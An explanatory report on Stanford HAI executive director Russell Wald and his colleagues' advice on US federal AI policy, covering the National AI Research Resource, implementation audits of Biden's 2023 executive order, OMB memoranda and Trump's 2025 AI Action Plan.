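# Russell Wald and US federal AI policy, from Biden's 2023 order to Trump's AI Action Plan

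## Who is Russell Wald, and how does Stanford HAI reach the White House and federal agencies?

Russell Wald is the executive director of the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), which studies AI and advises governments on it. He came to the job from government relations and has a degree in political science and global studies from UCLA. He was in HAI's leadership when President Biden signed a long executive order on AI in October 2023 and when President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025. Trump's administration published an AI Action Plan that July. HAI's scholars sent advice to both administrations, and much of it goes back to work they had done by 2022: a campaign for public computing power and a count of how many earlier AI mandates agencies had carried out.

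### Wald's career

Wald led government relations for the Hoover Institution, a policy research centre at Stanford, from 2016 to 2020, according to *Russell Wald*, a profile by George Mason University's National Security Institute, where he is a visiting fellow. His portfolio covered national security, cyber and technology policy. In an earlier Hoover post he ran the Stanford Congressional Cyber Boot Camp, and he later set up a similar boot camp at HAI to teach lawmakers about new technologies.

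Wald joined HAI in 2020 as its first director of policy and then became managing director for policy and society. On November 7, 2023, eight days after Biden signed his order, Stanford HAI (2023) announced that Wald was its new deputy director, in charge of research, education, policy, corporate programmes and administration. The date of his promotion to executive director is less clear. The Milken Institute's *Russell Wald*, a speaker's profile for its 2024 Global Conference, lists him as deputy director. The Stanford Daily's *HAI executive director calls for reform in academia to stay competitive* (2025) shows that he was executive director by January 20, 2025. HAI's website uses the new title on a news item dated November 22, 2024, which suggests he was promoted that autumn, though the institute may have added the title later.

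### HAI, RegLab and CRFM

HAI funds research, teaches officials and publishes the AI Index, a yearly statistical report on the field. Its co-directors during this period were the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and the philosopher John Etchemendy, a former Stanford provost. HAI often writes with two other Stanford groups. The Regulation, Evaluation, and Governance Lab (RegLab), led by the law professor Daniel Ho, studies how government agencies work. The Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) studies foundation models, the large general-purpose systems on which developers build many applications. The three groups made a joint submission on the AI Action Plan (Stanford CRFM, RegLab and HAI, 2025).

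This report attributes a text to Wald only if he signed it or it quotes him. It attributes everything else to the colleagues who wrote it, even where HAI published it, because with so much joint work it is easy to credit Wald with things he did not write. HAI's papers name their authors, and its best-known early white paper included a notice that the views in it were the authors' own.

### The instruments of federal AI policy

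An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies. It has the force of law within the executive branch, but only Congress can appropriate money, and a later president can revoke the order.

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, issues memoranda that fill in the details of executive orders. These memoranda also bind agencies, so OMB can use them to set deadlines, demand plans and require each agency to appoint a particular official. They are no more durable than orders. Stanford HAI's *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI* covers Biden's order and the 2024 memorandum that put part of it into practice, both of which the government has since rescinded.

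Guidelines from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department, are legally binding only if a law, an order or a contract requires compliance. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, is voluntary.

In a request for information, an agency publicly asks for written advice before it makes a decision. Anyone may answer. In one notice in the Federal Register (2025), the government's official journal, the agency asked for one response per person or institution, ideally two pages long and never more than ten. Agencies don't have to adopt any of the advice they receive.

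Responding to a request for information is the most visible way for an outside institute to reach the federal government, but HAI has had others. Li sat on a federal task force. Ho served on the government's national AI advisory body and advised the Labor Department. In 2023 Li and the political scientist Rob Reich, then an associate director of HAI, met Biden in San Francisco. A seat on a task force probably carries more influence than one public comment among many. Once an order is in force, an institute can also check whether agencies have done what it requires and publish the results.

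### The National AI Research Resource

HAI's longest campaign concerns the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a public programme to give researchers computing power and data. Wald told its history in Stanford HAI's *Stanford Team Develops a Blueprint for a National AI Research Resource* (2021). Li and Etchemendy proposed the idea in October 2019 as a national research cloud. In March 2020 they announced that 21 other universities had joined Stanford's call for it. HAI then worked with a coalition to get a bill through Congress, and the National AI Research Resource Task Force Act became law on January 1, 2021. The act only set up a task force to plan the resource, and Li became a member.

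*Building a National AI Research Resource* (Ho, King and colleagues, 2021) states in its disclosures that Wald built the coalition and lobbied Congress to pass the act. He was one of the October 2021 white paper's four principal authors. The paper grew out of a Stanford Law School course and was also the team's response to the task force's request for information.

The paper's case rests on the cost of AI research. Ho and colleagues cite an estimate that DeepMind spent more than $25 million to train AlphaGo Zero, its Go-playing program. The total 2019 budget of Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute was $90 million. Researchers had also moved to industry. In 2011 new AI PhDs were about as likely to enter academia as industry, but ten years later two-thirds went to industry and fewer than a quarter to academia. Ho and colleagues feared that research with no early commercial use would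 decline. Route Fifty's *Driving AI innovation through a National Research Cloud* (2021) reported that Wald made the same point at a webinar on the paper, saying that basic research, with longer horizons and no need for profit, had led to GPS and the internet.

Under the blueprint, any academic whom a US university allows to lead research projects would receive a basic allotment of computing time without a grant application, and could apply for more. Students would get access through those academics. The same system would offer government data in tiers, with data that is already public open to every user and restricted data requiring an application for each project. The blueprint proposed starting with low-risk material such as satellite images and leaving tax or veterans' records for later. Anyone who asked for restricted data or extra computing time would also have to write a statement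 on the ethics of the project.

The hardest choice was whether the government should own computers or rent time on commercial clouds. Owning computers costs less when they run almost continuously, but commercial clouds can expand sooner, and researchers already know their software. Ho and colleagues recommended subsidising time on commercial clouds at once and piloting publicly owned machines to see whether the government could provide the same service in the long run.

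### The dispute over large cloud companies

The AI Now Institute and Data & Society (2021), two research organisations critical of the technology industry, answered the same request for information on October 1, 2021 and urged the task force to drop the idea of shared infrastructure. They argued that only the large technology companies could supply computing on this scale in the short to medium term, so a programme to "democratize" AI would pay those companies to extend their control of the field and make them harder to regulate. They noted that Etchemendy himself had told *Science* it would be "a huge mistake" to build something like a supercomputer centre because it would soon be obsolete. They also thought HAI viewed AI research too narrowly, favouring work that needs huge datasets and neglecting law, history, anthropology and the knowledge of the people whom AI systems affect. They wanted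 the money to go to scholarships and research on AI's social effects, and they wanted the NAIRR paused until the privacy problems of government data were solved.

There was some reason to suspect that the research cloud's design served HAI's donors, though the companies' support doesn't prove it. Amazon Web Services, Google, IBM and Nvidia had endorsed the cloud, according to VentureBeat's *AWS, Google, and Mozilla back national AI research cloud bill in Congress* (2020). HAI took money and cloud computing support from Amazon Web Services, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI, among others. The blueprint disclosed this support and cited an HAI policy that bars donors from dictating research topics or controlling publication.

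Ho, King and Wald replied in *Do we really want Facebook and Amazon to rule AI?*, an opinion article published in The Hill on November 8, 2021. They wrote that private companies already dominated AI research and that the concentration would get worse without a public resource. Giving more academics computing power, they argued, would also let more people audit commercial systems. To other critics, who wanted to rely entirely on private cloud credits, they pointed out that many universities had found commercial clouds three to eight times as expensive as their own systems. Google and IBM answered the charge of entrenchment by favouring several providers over one, FedScoop reported, which would limit the power of any one cloud company but not that of the industry.

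The Stanford reply meets only part of the objection. Doing nothing would leave AI research with the companies, but AI Now and Data & Society were asking where the public money would go, and under the blueprint the first of it would go to commercial clouds. Publicly owned machines would address that concern, and the United States has experience with them. The blueprint cited Summit at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, the world's most powerful supercomputer from 2018 to 2020, but proposed only a pilot for such machines. It also acknowledged that the resource would not "categorically prevent or shift the centralization of power" in the industry and was no substitute for antitrust policy.

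The task force kept the idea of shared infrastructure. It reviewed 84 public responses, according to the Federal Register (2022), and published an interim report in May 2022. Stanford HAI welcomed the report in *Recommendations on Implementing Initial Findings and Recommendations* (2022), saying that a large majority of its recommendations "aligned very closely" with the blueprint. That is HAI's own assessment, and because Li was on the task force, the match cannot show that the written comment persuaded anyone. The final report put the cost at $2.6 billion over six years, according to HPCwire, and Congress had to provide the money.

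So the campaign returned to Congress, where members introduced the CREATE AI Act, a bill to establish the NAIRR in law, in the summer of 2023. On August 7, Wald published "We Must Pass the Create AI Act" as sole author. *Russell Wald*, Stanford HAI's list of his writings, summarises the article's argument that the bill would create resources for academics in AI and that America's AI future depends on it. He was still making the case to reporters in November 2024.

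### Advice on the national research plan

In February 2022 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published *Request for Information to the Update of the National Artificial Intelligence Research* (2022), seeking comments on the government's plan for AI research. Ho, King, Wald and Daniel Zhang, also of HAI, answered on March 9 with a broader set of eight recommendations in Stanford HAI's *Recommendations on Updating the National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2022).

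They asked for larger research budgets outside defence, above all for infrastructure, and for more work across disciplines on how people and AI systems work together. They wanted the government to address AI's ethical, legal and social effects, rewrite its purchasing rules for AI, and open more of its data to academics. They also wanted evaluators to test each model in the exact setting it is intended for, with NIST and other agencies responsible for benchmarks. Finally, they asked for immigration rules and federal hiring that would bring in technical talent, and for closer ties between government, universities and industry.

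The government published its revised plan in May 2023. According to NITRD's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023), officials judged the strategies of the 2019 plan broadly valid and added a ninth, on international collaboration. HAI's eight recommendations follow the eight strategies of the 2019 plan almost heading by heading, so most of their overlap with the revised plan comes from the earlier plan and isn't evidence of HAI's influence. None of the eight headings mentions international collaboration. Wald and seven co-authors did propose a multilateral AI research institute in a separate white paper of May 2022, but no evidence links that paper to the new strategy.

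### Did agencies carry out the orders they already had?

Stanford HAI's *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America's AI Strategy*, a white paper written with RegLab and published on December 20, 2022, examined three measures from Trump's first term: a 2019 executive order on American leadership in AI, a 2020 order on trustworthy AI in government, and the AI in Government Act of 2020. Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Ho wrote the paper, and Wald did not sign it.

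The three authors went through each text line by line and found 45 instructions to federal bodies, such as "shall publish" or "shall review". In October and November 2022, they searched public sources for evidence that each one had been carried out. They then looked closely at two disclosure requirements. The 2019 order required agencies to publish plans setting out their authority to regulate AI, and the authors checked 41 agencies for these plans. The 2020 order required agencies to publish inventories of how they use AI, and the authors checked up to 220 agencies for these.

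They could confirm fewer than 40% of the 45 requirements. About 88% of the agencies that probably owed a regulatory plan had not produced one. In the later conference version, *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023) report that nearly half of agencies had published no inventory, including some that demonstrably used machine learning. The white paper's summary puts the share at "roughly half or more". The share depends on which agencies one counts, and they complained that the mandates left this unclear.

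The 40% figure is a minimum for compliance, because a search of public sources will miss work that agencies did without announcing it. This is less of a problem for the inventories, which agencies were required to publish. The Government Accountability Office later reviewed 23 agencies and found that most of the inventories they had filed were not fully complete and accurate, according to FedScoop's *Agency AI inventories not comprehensive, accurate, GAO reports*.

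Lawrence and colleagues blamed vague instructions and a shortage of expertise, staff and committed leadership. They asked for mandates that name the agencies and the kinds of AI they cover, more money from Congress for technical staff, and senior officials who would treat the requirements as more than a formality. In November 2023, Lawrence and Ho applied the same line-by-line count to Biden's new order, this time with Wald among their co-authors.

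## What did Wald and his Stanford colleagues make of Biden's order, and was it carried out?

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, on October 30, 2023. Three days later Wald and seven colleagues from HAI, RegLab and CRFM called it "a major step forward" in Stanford HAI's *Decoding the White House AI Executive Order’s Achievements* (2023).

The order was very broad. Developers of the largest AI models had to report to the Commerce Department, and NIST had to write guidelines for testing such models. Other departments had to ease visas for AI experts, advise employers on AI at work and guard against discrimination. The National Science Foundation had to launch a pilot of the NAIRR, which HAI had long promoted. Agencies had to appoint chief AI officers, and a new White House AI Council of cabinet-level officials would oversee the effort. Outside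 national security, the order required little of private companies, since broad rules for them would have needed an act of Congress.

### What the Stanford group praised and doubted

The eight scholars were most pleased with the chief AI officers, the White House council, the research support and a plan to hire AI specialists into government. They wrote that many of them had been calling for these measures "for quite some time", so they were partly praising their own proposals.

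They also welcomed the immigration measures, noting that temporary visa holders earned nearly 40% of US doctorates in science and engineering in 2021. The order told the Labor Department to ask the public about updating Schedule A, which lists occupations with a faster route to a green card and had barely changed since 1991. The effect depended on how agencies defined an expert in AI or "other critical and emerging technologies". A broad definition that included cybersecurity, which had an estimated 700,000 jobs to fill, could greatly expand immigration programmes, while a narrow one would make almost no difference.

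Wald and his colleagues had doubts about the order's approach to hiring. The government's personnel office was already more than two years late with an AI hiring task that Congress had set in 2020, and fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs went into the public sector. The order relied on fellowships and short-term digital teams, but the Stanford group thought agencies needed technical staff who would stay long enough to learn which problems were worth solving. That takes money, which they described as perhaps the most important thing that only Congress could supply.

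They also thought the order did little for transparency. It required developers to give the government the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harm. The European Union's AI Act and the G7's code of conduct put more weight on disclosure, which the Stanford group regarded as the right starting point for governing foundation models. They also warned that a later president could revoke the order "with the stroke of a pen", as Trump did less than fifteen months later.

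### The threshold of 10^26 operations

Under the order, whether a developer had to report a model depended on the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it. Until the Commerce Department chose a better test, developers had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower.

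Stanford HAI's tracker of the order reproduces the full text of these rules. Companies above the threshold had to report their training plans, who held the model's weights, how they protected those weights from theft, and their red-team results. Owners of computing clusters that could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second also had to report. At that speed, a cluster would take just under twelve days to perform 10^26 operations.

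Wald and his co-authors cited an estimate that OpenAI had used 2.1 x 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, and described this as "just shy" of the threshold. But it is only about a fifth of the 10^26 threshold, so OpenAI could have used almost five times as much computing without having to report. On that estimate, the rule was aimed at the next generation of models rather than those people were using in 2023.

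They objected mainly to using computing power as the measure at all. The order gave no reason for that choice and no source for the number, though the same figure appears in earlier work on frontier AI by Markus Anderljung and colleagues. The Stanford group asked why a model should attract scrutiny because its developer had spent a lot on it, rather than because it had demonstrably affected or harmed society. Their examples were programs that discover toxic chemicals and AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins. They argued that people could do much more harm with such systems, which developers can train with far less computing. The lower biological threshold partly addresses this objection, but neither threshold might cover a program trained on chemical compounds.

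Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler gave the fullest reply in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They argue that training compute is the best first filter available because it tends to rise with a model's capabilities, developers can estimate it before training begins, and outsiders can check it. They accept that it is an imperfect measure of risk, so they would use it only to pick out models for closer examination and would base each model's safeguards on tests of that model.

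This is a good defence of the order's reporting requirement. Demonstrated harm couldn't have triggered the report, because a model still in training hasn't harmed anyone. The defence doesn't address small specialised models, and it would be weaker if Congress or a state attached heavier duties to the same threshold. The Stanford group foresaw that other US policies might reuse the threshold.

They also saw that a better-targeted rule would have drawbacks. The order told the Commerce Department to propose rules under which cloud companies would report foreign customers who trained large models. "FLOPS are easy to measure, substantive risk is not," they wrote, referring to computing operations. A cloud company can count operations without knowing much about its customer's work, but to judge whether the model was dangerous, it might have to inspect the customer's data and training runs, which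 raises problems of privacy and surveillance.

### Checking the order line by line

HAI and RegLab had studied earlier AI mandates in 2022, and this time they began tracking the requirements right away. Stanford HAI's *By the Numbers* (2023), which Wald wrote with eight others, introduced a public tracker of the order on November 16. The spreadsheet listed 150 requirements, with the federal body responsible for each, its deadline and whether the public would have a say.

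The order contained 150 requirements and gave lead responsibility to more than 50 bodies. White House offices had 25 requirements and the Commerce Department had 24. The most common subject was bringing AI talent into government, with 21 requirements. Of the 150, 108 (72%) had a fixed deadline, and 94% of those deadlines fell within a year.

Deadlines applied to 90% of the order's requirements on safety, 64% of those on civil rights, and half of those on workers and on privacy. Stanford HAI suggested that the White House considered security most urgent, and that some of the other work had no natural end date. The difference mattered because the earlier research had confirmed the implementation of a considerably higher share of tasks with deadlines than of tasks without them.

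The first batch of deadlines passed on January 28, 2024, and the White House published a list of completed actions. Stanford HAI's *Transparency of AI EO Implementation* (2024) checked that list. Seven people signed this update, but Wald did not. Of the 21 requirements that were due and that the White House counted as complete, they confirmed 11 (52%) as fully carried out, judged eight to be in progress, and found no conclusive evidence for the other two. Their headline figure was 90% because it included the eight in progress. HAI's later summary uses the 52%.

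As in the 2022 study, neither figure is a completion rate. The researchers looked for public evidence separate from the White House's list, and they couldn't confirm some work because it was secret. Details of agencies' assessments of the risks of AI in critical infrastructure might have helped an attacker, and the Department of Homeland Security didn't publish them. Other agencies published very little. The researchers found nothing beyond the White House's list to show that the Transportation Department had set up an AI working group, though it may well have done so.

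Some disagreements were about what counted as finished. The White House listed the reporting rule for large models as implemented because the Commerce Department had begun demanding information from developers. The Stanford tracker listed it as in progress because the department hadn't said which companies had to comply and would need to keep collecting and evaluating their reports.

At 180 days Stanford HAI could confirm 49 of the 69 requirements (71%) that were due and that the White House claimed were complete. The institute's summary lists no authors, so it doesn't show whether Wald was involved. In February HAI had counted 48 more deadlines in the second 90 days. Added to the first 21, that makes 69, so the White House seems to have claimed every requirement due in the first six months. Late evidence on the first 21 can't fully explain the rise from 52%. Even if the researchers had confirmed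 all of those by then, the other 28 confirmations would be 58% of the 48 newer requirements.

An audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, also supports the White House's account, though only for a small part of the order. GAO examined 13 requirements on management and hiring that were due by the end of March 2024. According to its report *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), agencies had fully implemented all 13 by June. GAO chose requirements with clear expectations, which are the easiest to complete and check.

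On the order's first anniversary, the White House said that agencies had finished on schedule every action due that year, "more than one hundred in all", according to Axios' *AI executive order hits 1 year mark* (2024). That fits HAI's count of roughly 100 deadlines in the first year. But the Stanford researchers last updated their findings on June 18, 2024, so their tracker can't confirm the claim for the later months.

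Agencies therefore seem to have done most of what the order asked by the dates it set, a much better record than under the orders of 2019 and 2020. The effect of this work is harder to judge, because many of the requirements were for reports, plans and guidance. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions* (2024) lists a framework for screening synthetic DNA orders, to stop people using AI to make dangerous biological materials, but the related requirements would start only 180 days later. The NAIRR pilot had more immediate results. The National Science Foundation launched it in January 2024 with ten other federal agencies and 25 outside partners, and by late July more than 80 research teams had received access to its resources, according to Axios' *Biden administration hits AI executive order deadlines* (2024).

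### Rules for the government's own AI

Two days after Biden signed the order, OMB published a draft memorandum on how agencies should use AI. It proposed extra safeguards for "rights-impacting" AI, which included systems affecting access to government benefits. Agencies would have to assess each system's impact, consult the people it affected, tell those it harmed, and let them appeal or choose a human decision-maker instead.

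Stanford scholars responded in two letters. Stanford HAI's *Responses to OMB's Request for Comment on Draft Policy Guidance* (2023) lists Ho as an author of both and does not list Wald for either. HAI describes one letter as a response on behalf of RegLab, although its six signers wrote that they were acting in an individual capacity.

In that letter, Stanford RegLab (2023) supported the chief AI officers but cautioned that they would need staff, money and authority. Its main complaint was that the definition of rights-impacting AI could cover almost anything. The draft applied to AI whose output "serves as a basis for" a decision with a significant effect, and the signers wanted this changed to "the principal basis". They also wanted the rules limited to significant benefits and services, since the draft could be read to cover campsite permits and parcel postage prices.

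One of their examples was the Postal Service, which began using machines to read characters in 1965. An extreme reading of the draft would let anyone posting a letter insist that a person read the address. A more serious case was the Internal Revenue Service, where staff were still typing in figures from paper tax returns and had a backlog of 10.2 million. The signers feared that heavy procedures would keep agencies from adopting simple tools that would help people get benefits sooner. They also objected to the draft's rule on bias, which would have barred a system with significant disparities that an agency couldn't mitigate. The existing human process might be worse, so they asked OMB to allow a system that reduced the disparities.

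Nine civil-society groups, including the American Civil Liberties Union, wanted the safeguards strengthened. In a joint summary, the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Priorities for Office of Management & Budget Memorandum*, they asked OMB to keep every use on its list of rights-impacting systems. Some of the groups also wanted agencies to explain AI decisions to the people affected, and one asked for a ban on especially risky uses such as emotion recognition.

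Much of this dispute was about waivers, which would let a chief AI officer exempt a system from the draft's safeguards. The RegLab signers expected officials to avoid granting waivers for fear of criticism, so that unnecessary procedures would hold up harmless tools. The civil-society groups expected officials to grant too many and asked for a strong presumption against them. Nobody yet knew which group was right, because hardly any of these officers had been appointed.

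OMB issued the final memorandum, M-24-10, on March 28, 2024, and explained its changes in *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024). Several of the changes match the RegLab letter. The final definition covers AI whose output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision, which is almost the wording the signers proposed. Agencies could use their existing appeals processes for AI decisions. They would have to stop using a system because of negative public feedback only if they concluded that the system did more harm than good. OMB also named cases, such as fraud detection and criminal investigations, in which people might not be able to opt out.

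The civil-society groups won some changes too. Chief AI officers would have to recertify each waiver every year and publish a summary of the reasons for it. OMB added uses of facial recognition and other biometric identification to the list of systems it presumed to affect rights, though it removed some other uses and refused to ban any outright. It moved the deadline for the safeguards from August 1 to December 1, 2024, after many commenters said that agencies needed more time.

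The other Stanford letter was about open-source software, whose code anyone may inspect and reuse. Ho, the CRFM director Percy Liang and five others asked OMB to link its AI rules to existing federal policy favouring such software. The final memorandum adds a subsection requiring agencies to share AI code written for them, including models and their weights, with some exceptions. OMB wrote that this was consistent with the existing policy. But it received 208 submissions and its explanation refers only to "commenters", so the similarity doesn't show whose argument persuaded it.

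### Open models and chief AI officers

HAI scholars commented on open models, whose weights anyone can download, twice more in 2024. In March a group from HAI, CRFM, RegLab and other institutions advised the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency. They asked it to consider "marginal risk", the danger an open model adds beyond what people can already do with closed models or a search engine. NTIA used the same idea in its July report and recommended monitoring open models but not restricting them for now. In September HAI, CRFM and RegLab scholars commented on draft guidelines from NIST's AI Safety Institute, which evaluated advanced models. They asked for stronger guidance on testing by outsiders and again opposed limiting open release without evidence of marginal risk. Both were group comments, so neither shows what Wald himself thought.

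The last of these studies, Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates*, was again about the chief AI officers. It was published on January 17, 2025, and covered 266 agencies. Its six authors included Ho but not Wald. According to Stanford RegLab's summary of the paper, 19 of the 24 major agencies had posted their plans for complying with M-24-10 on time. Nearly all the agencies that appointed a chief AI officer chose someone who already worked there. Appointing insiders met the requirement quickly and put people who knew the agency in the role, but it brought in little of the new expertise that Wald and his co-authors had wanted in 2023.

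## What did Stanford HAI ask of the Trump administration, and what did the AI Action Plan contain?

President Trump revoked Biden's AI order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. He used Executive Order 14148, which cancelled many of Biden's orders at once, as the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025) later confirmed to Congress. On January 23, he signed a replacement, Executive Order 14179. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and gave officials 180 days to write an action plan for doing so.

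The administration's stated reason was that Biden's order held back innovation. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America’s AI Leadership* (2025) called the order's requirements for companies "unnecessarily burdensome" and warned that they would stifle the private sector. The fact sheet doesn't identify any specific requirement or estimate the cost.

### What survived the revocation

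Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025) points out that revoking the order did not undo the actions agencies had already taken under it. Trump's new order separately required officials to review every such action and suspend, revise or rescind any that conflicted with the new policy.

Trump also at first kept Biden's order on data centres and their power supply, signed six days before Biden left office. Frazier (2025), in *Trump Rescinds Biden AI Executive Order*, suggested that Trump kept it because he wanted the industry to grow. Trump revoked the order on July 23, 2025, according to Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*. The administration published its AI Action Plan the same day. NIST's AI Safety Institute continued under a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

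The Trump administration also kept chief AI officers. The new order gave OMB 60 days to revise M-24-10, Biden's rules for the government's own use of AI. OMB director Russell Vought issued the replacement, M-25-21, on April 3. Vought (2025), in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, told every agency to "retain or designate" a chief AI officer within 60 days. He also kept the inventories of AI uses, the testing of sensitive systems before use, and the public summaries of waivers.

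Biden's OMB had placed sensitive systems in two categories, one for effects on people's rights and one for effects on safety. Vought merged them into a single "high-impact" category. It covers AI whose output serves as "a principal basis" for a significant decision, keeping Biden-era wording that was close to RegLab's proposal. Agencies got another year to comply. According to Brookings, the new list of high-impact uses leaves out some earlier entries, including election infrastructure and copying a person's likeness without consent.

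Stanford HAI discontinued its tracker of Biden's order when the order ended. It left the spreadsheet, which had not been updated for seven months, online with a notice that there would be no further updates.

### The letter of March 15, 2025

When the government asked for advice on its action plan, Wald signed a reply with six colleagues from HAI, CRFM and RegLab: Caroline Meinhardt, Daniel Zhang, Rishi Bommasani, Jennifer King, Percy Liang and Daniel Ho. *Response to OSTP's Request for Information* (Stanford HAI, 2025) summarises the reply's four priorities, and the letter itself (Stanford HAI, 2025) contains the reasoning.

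The signers put open models first. When a model's weights are public, researchers can adapt it, repeat each other's experiments on it and look for its flaws. Small companies can also build on it without depending on a large company. The signers therefore opposed broad restrictions on open models. They asked the government to fund research on sharing models securely and to develop benchmarks for responsible openness. They preferred such technical measures to strict liability rules, which they thought open-model developers could not realistically meet.

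They supported this with an argument about China. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had shown how much open development could advance a country's AI. The signers wrote that China's progress did not depend on American openness, and that if the United States restricted its open models, people around the world would use Chinese ones. DeepSeek's success is good evidence for the last point, since it gave users a strong alternative. It is weaker evidence that Chinese developers gain little from American models, because a company that can build its own models can still learn from a rival's.

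The second priority was public money for science. The signers repeated the 2021 blueprint's argument that companies neglect research with no early commercial use, this time citing the gene-editing method CRISPR as an example of what universities had produced. They also cited ImageNet, the federally funded image collection that helped start the current era of AI. They asked the government to establish and fully fund the NAIRR. The Energy Department's supercomputers had sped up the search for drugs during the pandemic, and access to government data had let RegLab's own researchers find inefficiencies in tax administration and the mass handling of claims.

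Third came what they called evidence-based policy. They argued that governments still lack reliable information about what AI systems can do and how they fail, and they proposed three inexpensive remedies:

- **Transparency.** Developers would disclose more about their business practices, the resources behind their models, and the models' risks and limits. Scores had improved on CRFM's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which grades companies on disclosure, and the signers took this as a sign that disclosure need not cost much.
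- **Incident reporting.** The government would require or encourage reports of harmful AI behaviour, from a wrong medical diagnosis to help with making a pathogen. The Food and Drug Administration and the federal cybersecurity agency already run comparable systems.
- **Safe harbours.** Companies would have to promise not to punish outsiders who test their models in good faith, and the Justice Department would commit not to prosecute them.

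The last priority was expertise in government. The signers wanted to keep the chief AI officers and expand their role beyond checking compliance to weighing new uses of AI against its harms. They asked for more staff, money and computing power for NIST, and for enough technical talent inside agencies to avoid relying on vendors for oversight. They also wanted closer work with the states, where legislators had introduced more than 700 AI bills in 2024. They accepted that inconsistent state laws create uncertainty, and proposed that federal agencies address it by sharing expertise and voluntary standards with the states while "respecting state autonomy".

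### What had changed since 2023

Five of the seven signers (Meinhardt, Zhang, Bommasani, Wald and Ho) had also written the analysis of Biden's order in November 2023, and most of their requests carried over. In both years they wanted chief AI officers with real authority, public support for research, permanent technical staff in government and more disclosure by developers.

They changed some of their arguments. In 2023 they had presented the European Union's AI Act and the G7's code of conduct as models of disclosure. In 2025 they mentioned neither, and argued that safeguards would build users' trust and so increase the "commercialization and adoption of AI". They mentioned China when arguing for open models, basic research and the NAIRR. The letter does not use the term "marginal risk", which Stanford scholars had relied on in their 2024 comments on open models.

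The 2023 analysis discussed visas and green cards for foreign AI experts at length, but the 2025 letter doesn't mention immigration, even where it warns of a shrinking supply of talent. The signers also pointed out that their research on how AI orders are carried out began with those of "the first Trump administration".

These changes suited the Trump administration, whose declared policy was AI dominance and whose party had campaigned against immigration. The appeal to competition wasn't only tactical, since DeepSeek's rise had given the signers new evidence for it, but the letter can't show how much of the change came from conviction.

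### The plan, request by request

The administration published its plan on July 23, 2025. The table compares the letter with the plan's text as archived in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents (*2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025).

| Request in the letter | What the plan contains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Protect and promote open models | A "supportive environment" for them; developers decide what to release | Adopted |
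| Sustain funding for basic research | Priority for research on new kinds of AI; no sums | Partly adopted |
| Establish and fully fund the NAIRR | A bigger pilot with company resources and a "lean" operations capability | Partly adopted |
| Require or promote disclosure by developers | No general disclosure rule for developers | Absent |
| Set up reporting of harmful incidents | A centre for sharing information on AI security threats | Partly adopted |
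| Protect outside researchers | A hackathon for academics; no legal protection | Absent |
| Give NIST the means to evaluate models | Many new tasks and a recruitment drive; no budget | Partly adopted |
| Keep chief AI officers | Their council becomes the main forum for coordination | Adopted |
| Build technical expertise in agencies | Staff exchanges and training | Partly adopted |
| Work with states on AI governance | Less federal money for states with burdensome AI rules | Reversed |

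The administration went further than the Stanford group in promoting open models. It argued that they could become global standards and so have "geostrategic value", and it told the Commerce Department to help small and medium-sized businesses adopt them. But its recommendations on open models omit research on secure sharing and benchmarks for responsible openness, which were half of what the letter proposed.

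The AI Action Plan also only partly met Stanford's request on the NAIRR. It called for leading technology companies to supply more computing power, data and models to the pilot, and proposed a financial market in which universities and start-ups could buy computing time without long contracts. The Stanford signers wanted the NAIRR partly to stop a few dominant companies from controlling AI development. A programme that depends on those companies' contributions gives researchers more to work with, but does less to reduce the companies' power. The plan met some of the request for data by proposing secure systems in which researchers could use restricted federal records.

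The government has since carried out the plan's promise of an operations body. In September 2026 the San Diego Supercomputer Center and the Texas Advanced Computing Center launched the NAIRR Operations Center, according to UC San Diego Today's *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem* (2026). *NSF Creates Operations Center for AI Research Resource* (Jamison, 2026) also reports the joint arrangement. The National Science Foundation (NSF) created the centre, which moves the NAIRR beyond its pilot's temporary management. In August the NSF had announced a separate programme of regional computing hubs, run with state and local governments. The centre's launch doesn't settle whether the NAIRR will ever receive close to the sum the federal task force proposed.

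The plan is most detailed on evaluation. CAISI would work with developers to test whether advanced models could be used in cyberattacks or to make weapons. It would also examine Chinese models for hidden security flaws and censorship. NIST would help other agencies run their own tests. It would also remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework, a change the Stanford group had not asked for.

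For AI incidents, the administration proposed an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, led by the Department of Homeland Security, through which operators of power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure could warn each other of threats. This covers attacks that corrupt a hospital's AI system, but probably not the letter's own example, in which a system that nobody attacked gave a patient the wrong diagnosis. Trump continued the emphasis on security in June 2026, when he signed an order directing agencies to prioritise the cyber defence of federal systems, as described in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

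The plan comes closest to protecting outside researchers with its proposed hackathon, a government-organised event where academics would test AI systems for vulnerabilities. Researchers who find flaws outside the event would have no more protection than before.

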